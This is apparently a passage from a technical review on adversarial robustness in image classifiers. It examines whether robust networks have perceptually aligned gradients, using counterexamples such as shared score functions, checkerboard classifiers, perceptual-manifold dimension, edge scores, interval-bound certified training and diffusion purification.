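Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every class score $z_i$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image, including attacked ones, so robust accuracy, the loss and the loss gradient all stay the same. But the gradient of each class score changes from $\nabla_x z_i$ to $\nabla_x z_i + \nabla_x h$, and one can choose $h$ freely.

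Suppose a two-pixel image is $(3, 4)$ and the gradients for "cat" and "dog" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Adding $h(x) = 5\|x\|_2^2$, whose gradient is $10x$, to both class scores changes these gradients to $(31, 40)$ and $(30, 41)$. Both now point in almost the same direction as the image. With a full-size photograph, a large enough multiple of $\|x\|_2^2$ would make every gradient map look like the photograph, even if the network had zero robust accuracy.

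*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, using Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from gradients at a late layer. After the alteration, the heat maps for class scores consistently highlighted the image's upper left corner, while those for the probabilities did not change.

The construction is less powerful against the generation test. The difference between two class-score gradients is still $(1, -1)$ in the example, so $h$ can give one class convincing features but cannot give each class its own. With $h(x) = q(x) - z_{\text{dog}}(x)$, the new "dog" score is exactly $q(x)$, which could be the "dog" score of a robust network. Following its gradient would produce dog images as good as that network's, although the altered classifier is as fragile as before. The "cat" gradient would be the robust dog gradient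 plus the fragile network's cat gradient minus its dog gradient.

The loss gradient is safer for testing alignment because it depends only on differences between class scores. Tsipras and colleagues used it for both their gradient maps and their generated images, so a function shared by all the class scores cannot explain their results. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss gradient can also be manipulated. Adding a rapid wave such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. That could alter a gradient map, but the wave's slope would keep changing sign over the many steps used to generate an image.

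Nobody adds such functions in normal training, but ordinary training doesn't control them either, since the loss is the same for every $h$. Srinivas and Fleuret tested one way of controlling them. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with score matching, which pushes each class score to behave like the log-probability of images of that class. The extra term is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 z_y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2^2\Big].$$

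The first part measures the curvature of the class score, and the second is a gradient penalty. The experiments compared the two parts together with the gradient penalty alone, and with a term that raises the curvature to worsen the match. They then generated images by following the class-score gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Generated images recognised |
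|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Training with score matching or the gradient penalty produced gradients that looked much better aligned. Classifier accuracy is a lenient test of alignment, since it was 59.5% for the ordinary network, whose images looked like noise to people, and guessing would give 1%. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching might have effects similar to adversarial training, but they measured only how the class scores reacted to random noise, not to adversarial attacks. The networks therefore remain possible counterexamples, although score matching includes a gradient penalty that probably provides at least some robustness.

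## Robust models whose gradients are not aligned

Adding the same function to every class score gives a non-robust network perceptually aligned gradients. The opposite case, a robust classifier whose gradients show nothing recognisable, is easy to construct in theory.

### A robust classifier that paints a checkerboard

Suppose that every image in two classes is a uniform grey, 224 by 224 pixels in colour, with independent noise of standard deviation $s = 0.1$ on each pixel value. Images in class A also contain a faint checkerboard that raises or lowers each value by $a = 2/255$. Images in class B contain its negative. If $m$ is the grey image and $c$ is the checkerboard with entries $+1$ and $-1$, then

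$$x = m + y\,a\,c + \eta, \qquad y = \pm 1, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of $w \cdot (x - m)$, so its gradient is $w$ everywhere. An L2 attack of size $\epsilon$ can lower the correct score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which gives a robust accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta - \epsilon}{s}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $c$, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is highest at $\theta = 0$ for every attack size, so the most robust linear classifier has the checkerboard itself as its gradient. Weights that vary smoothly across the image would be almost perpendicular to $c$ and do no better than guessing.

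The checkerboard is more than ten times weaker than the noise at each pixel, but its L2 norm over all 150,528 values is $a\sqrt{d} = 3.04$. Accuracy is still 99% under an L2 attack of size 2.8, which is close to the size of 3 that Santurkar and colleagues used for training on ImageNet.

Kaur and colleagues suggested that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers, and Etmann and colleagues described interpretable gradients as a general property of highly robust networks. The checkerboard classifier is an exception to both claims if they are about robustness alone. Its gradient points exactly along the difference between the classes, and following it turns an image of one class into an image of the other, but people don't recognise that difference as an object.

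The exception also depends on the threat model. An L-infinity attack of 4/255 turns one checkerboard into the other, so no classifier can do better than chance against it.

Natural photographs contain few such fine, regular patterns, which may be why robust networks rarely learn them. One could test this by adding the checkerboard to every training photograph of a dog and its negative to every photograph of a cat. People would still see dogs and cats, but a network trained against L2 attacks could become robust by detecting the checkerboard.

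### The dimension of confidently classified images

Real networks provide less clear-cut cases. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold for that class. On CIFAR-10, "confidently" means with a probability above 0.9. They drew samples from this set as follows:

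1. Fill an image with uniform random noise.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the class, then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat until the probability passes 0.9, then stop.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

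Variances of (1, 1, 1) give a dimension of 3, those of (4, 1, 1) give 2, and those of (1, 0, 0) give 1. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension grows. With limited samples, this measure gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly adversarially trained ones from the public RobustBench leaderboard. By both measures, the dimension fell as accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 rose. The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. They published samples from four of the networks side by side.

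| Network | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| Wong2020Fast | 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| Wu2020Adversarial_extra | 60.0% | 307 and 289 for the recognisable classes | Dog and horse recognisable |
| Peng2023Robust | 71.1% | 140, 133 and 80 for the recognisable classes | Horse, dog and deer recognisable |

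They found the same trend in ImageNet networks, where an ordinary ResNet-50 filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Samples from the more robust ImageNet networks showed textures and parts of objects.

At first sight, Wong2020Fast is a robust network without aligned gradients, and even Peng2023Robust fails for most classes. However, much of this comes from the sampling procedure. For $N$ samples of pure noise in $D$ dimensions, the participation ratio is about

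$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N},$$

or 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized images, the number that Salvatore and colleagues used. The ordinary network's value is therefore almost exactly that of the starting noise. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so sampling stops before the image has moved. The measured squared distance from the starting noise ranged from almost zero for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest. Two unrelated noise images are about 512 apart by the same measure. The dimension thus partly reflects how far an image has to move before the network becomes confident, which is closely related to robustness to begin with.

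Stopping early probably also explains the samples from Wong2020Fast. It was trained with single-step attacks from random starting points, much like Helland and VanHoudnos's FGSM-trained network. That network turned noise into clear objects when they kept taking steps regardless of its confidence. The two networks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Continuing to sample Wong2020Fast past 0.9 confidence would settle the question.

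Another drawback of the fixed threshold is that robust networks give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes many real photographs from the set. Ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. The samples are therefore unusually extreme images for a robust network but have normal confidence for an ordinary one.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability, because a set that fills most of the image space lies close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in an image space of dimension $D$, and the expected squared distance from a random image to it is at least $(D-d)/6$. For CIFAR-10, where $D = 3{,}072$, this lower bound is 2 at $d = 3{,}060$, 470 at $d = 250$ and 510 at $d = 10$. The model can explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but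 it predicts that reducing the dimension from 250 to the 10 of real photographs would increase the distance only slightly. It therefore doesn't explain why the best networks still fail on more than a quarter of images under attack.

The Wong2020Fast result is best seen as an artefact of the measure. The most robust networks are a partial exception, but only to the strong claim that following a robust network's gradient from any starting point leads to a recognisable object. Their unrecognisable samples show that these networks can assign high confidence to images that mean nothing to people, but not that their gradients are noisy at real photographs. For example, small attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which is one of this highly robust group, often changed what people saw.

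### Models that an edge score ranks too low

A robust model that does badly in the edge test of Wang and colleagues is another candidate. Their score, called structural gradient alignment, takes four steps:

1. Replace the entries of the loss gradient with their signs, usually after setting the weakest entries to zero, and merge the colour channels into a single grey picture.
2. Smooth this picture and a grey version of the photograph.
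3. In each, mark the pixels where brightness changes most abruptly, such as the top 5%.
4. Measure how well the two sets of marked pixels match.

One measure used for the last step is twice the number of shared marked pixels divided by the two pictures' combined number of marked pixels. If each picture has 100 marked pixels and 30 coincide, the score is 0.3.

The 38 models fall into four groups, with one ordinary ResNet-50 in two of them. The table shows the share of pairs of models that the score ranked in the same order as PGD accuracy, using ten photographs of faces or ten of places. The last column gives the results when the gradient's entries are shuffled.

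| Group | Models | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement: faces, places | After shuffling: faces, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, L2 attacks | 13 | 0% to 75% | 97%, 96% | 89%, 69% |
| Classifiers, L-infinity attacks | 14 | 0% to 66% | 87%, 87% | 80%, 77% |
| CLIP models, L-infinity attacks | 7 | 0% to 30% | 80%, 77% | 56%, 39% |
| Models that answer questions about images, L-infinity attacks | 5 | 58% to 91% | 76%, 70% | 34%, 54% |

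The relation is strong for classifiers, but the 97% mainly confirms that alignment rises with the training perturbation. Apart from the ordinary network, the first group consists of three residual networks trained at L2 sizes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Much of the agreement for classifiers also remains after shuffling, so it can't depend only on where the gradient is strong. This is possibly because some settings discard entries below a fixed threshold, so the number left depends on the gradient's size, which is related to robustness.

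The clearest exception is the CLIP model ViT-L/14, which ranks first under PGD but usually fifth by the edge score. Its low rank looks like an artefact of the score's settings. Seven models form 21 pairs, and moving the first model to fifth place reverses four of them, which limits agreement to 81%. Yet agreement averaged 96% for faces and 95% for places when Wang and colleagues, already knowing the PGD ranking, chose the settings for each set of photographs. Some settings must therefore put this model at or near the top. Part of that agreement may be luck, since they had 4,608 combinations to choose from, but the low rank is not a stable property of the model's gradients.

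The model's high rank under PGD isn't stable either. A question-answering model that used the same image encoder ranked fourth out of five under attack, with 85% accuracy.

The patchy gradients of robust ViT and XCiT networks are harder to dismiss because the patches are visible without any score. These networks are both robust and accurate, so they are informative cases, but their gradients still carry some structure. Among the three XCiT networks, the score agreed with PGD on 87% to 94% of comparisons, although Wang and colleagues chose the settings separately for this group. Most likely, robust training aligns these gradients and the architecture adds a patch grid. The networks are partial exceptions when judged by looking at a gradient map, and an image-generation test would show whether the grid matters for anything else.

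### Networks certified with interval bounds

PGD training searches for a harmful perturbation and may miss the worst one. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst possible loss. *Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to compute such a bound. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an L-infinity attacker could give it, then passes the intervals through the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) applied it to larger networks and produced the first provably robust ImageNet classifier, for 64-by-64 images and perturbations of 1/255.

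If the intervals entering a linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ have centres $u$ and half-widths $\delta$, those leaving it have

$$\text{centres } Wu + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,\delta.$$

A ReLU is simpler, because one only applies it to both ends of the interval. If the final intervals show that every wrong class scores below the true class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

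The bounds can be loose because the method ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal the same pixel and the output is their difference, which is always zero. If the pixel can vary by 0.1 either way, the method computes a half-width of 0.1 for each unit and 0.2 for the output.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that interval bounds for a two-layer linear network are exact only if all paths from a given pixel to a given output have the same sign. Training with interval bounds brought real networks close to this condition, whereas other robust training methods barely did. The paper describes the condition as a strong form of regularisation, which helps explain why networks trained this way lose accuracy.

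The condition has a consequence for gradients that Mao and colleagues did not explore. If every hidden unit has non-zero connections to every pixel and every class, the sign of the derivative of class score $z_i$ with respect to pixel $x_j$ must have the form

$$\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} = a_i\, b_j, \qquad a_i, b_j \in \{+1, -1\}.$$

At every pixel, the gradients of any two class scores would then have identical signs, or at every pixel they would have opposite signs. L-infinity PGD, which follows only the signs, could produce only two images for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Real networks are less constrained, because ReLU units switch on and off and convolutional filters connect each unit to only a few pixels. Still, this is a good reason to suspect that certified networks generate class features poorly.

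The available visualizations show a milder misalignment. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, examined which units in the last hidden layer a robustness proof relies on. They removed the least important units while the proof still held, then used gradients to map the remaining ones back to the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the maps for ordinary networks covered irrelevant parts of the image, and those for PGD-trained networks covered fewer. The maps for certified networks left out the irrelevant parts but also some meaningful ones. Those for networks trained with both certified and adversarial methods kept more of the meaningful parts.

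Those certified networks used CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter bounds to the intervals during training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 2.2/255 correctly classified 73.8% of clean images and 59.7% under PGD, but the method could certify only 49.5%. Such a network has learned a good deal about the classes but discarded useful information to make the proof possible.

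Certified networks therefore seem to be robust partly because they are less informative, much like the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues. The TRADES network that labelled every image "ship" is the extreme case. The maps of Banerjee and colleagues don't look like noise, so they aren't a true exception. However, they show internal units rather than class scores, and apparently no one has used interval-trained networks to make large-perturbation images.

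### Systems that clean the image first

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the attack from the image. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) added a little noise to each image, used a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack, and passed the result to an existing classifier. As in denoised smoothing, the classifier's own gradient can look like noise even when the system is robust. The classifier alone is not robust, so this is not an exception to the link between robustness and aligned gradients. The relevant gradient is that of the whole system, including the cleaning step, and Sastry and colleagues found that such a gradient can resemble the object.

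*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much the denoiser helps. It used a classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards one of four kinds of sports ball, generated 64 images with each method, and counted how many the guiding classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Gradient used | Intended class | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier alone | 15.6% | 126.5 |
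| Ordinary classifier through a one-step denoiser | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| The same, stabilised across steps | 85.9% | 24.3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, alone | 96.9% | 26.6 |

The ordinary classifier's gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular to each other, as random directions would be. The denoiser made them more consistent, but the large improvement came only with Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over successive steps and rescales them. The ordinary classifier classified only 27% of the noisy images correctly, so its gradients were poor partly because it had never learned to classify such images.

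In experiments on photographs of faces, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that putting the denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier restored its accuracy on noisy images. The classifier's gradient still changed more between similar noisy images than that of a classifier trained on noise. So two systems can both handle noise well but differ in how stable their gradients are. However, a stable gradient is not necessarily recognisable, and neither study tested adversarial attacks.

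For purification defences, a noisy system gradient could also mean that the robustness is overstated. In *DiffAttack* (Kang and Song, 2023), attacks designed for diffusion-based purifiers lowered their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20% compared with earlier attacks. *CLIPure* (2025), which cleans an image's representation inside CLIP, describes a test that hid how vulnerable the system was because the code failed to carry gradients through the cleaning steps. A purifier is a credible exception only if it stays robust when the attacker differentiates through every step.

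Some purifiers have no useful derivative, so *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how their outputs respond to changes instead. Without a useful derivative, a robust model can easily appear to be an exception to the link between robustness and aligned gradients. For example, suppose an adversarially trained network is preceded by a step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest 1/255. The system's gradient is then zero wherever it exists, because rounding removes very small changes to a pixel. Stored photographs already have such values, so their predictions stay the same. Any perturbation of up to 8/255 rounds to another perturbation of up to 8/255, so robust accuracy at that size cannot fall.

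This system is robust and informative, and its gradient map is blank only because gradients measure infinitely small changes. Changing each pixel by a whole brightness step and recording how the score changes would closely approximate the original network's gradient.
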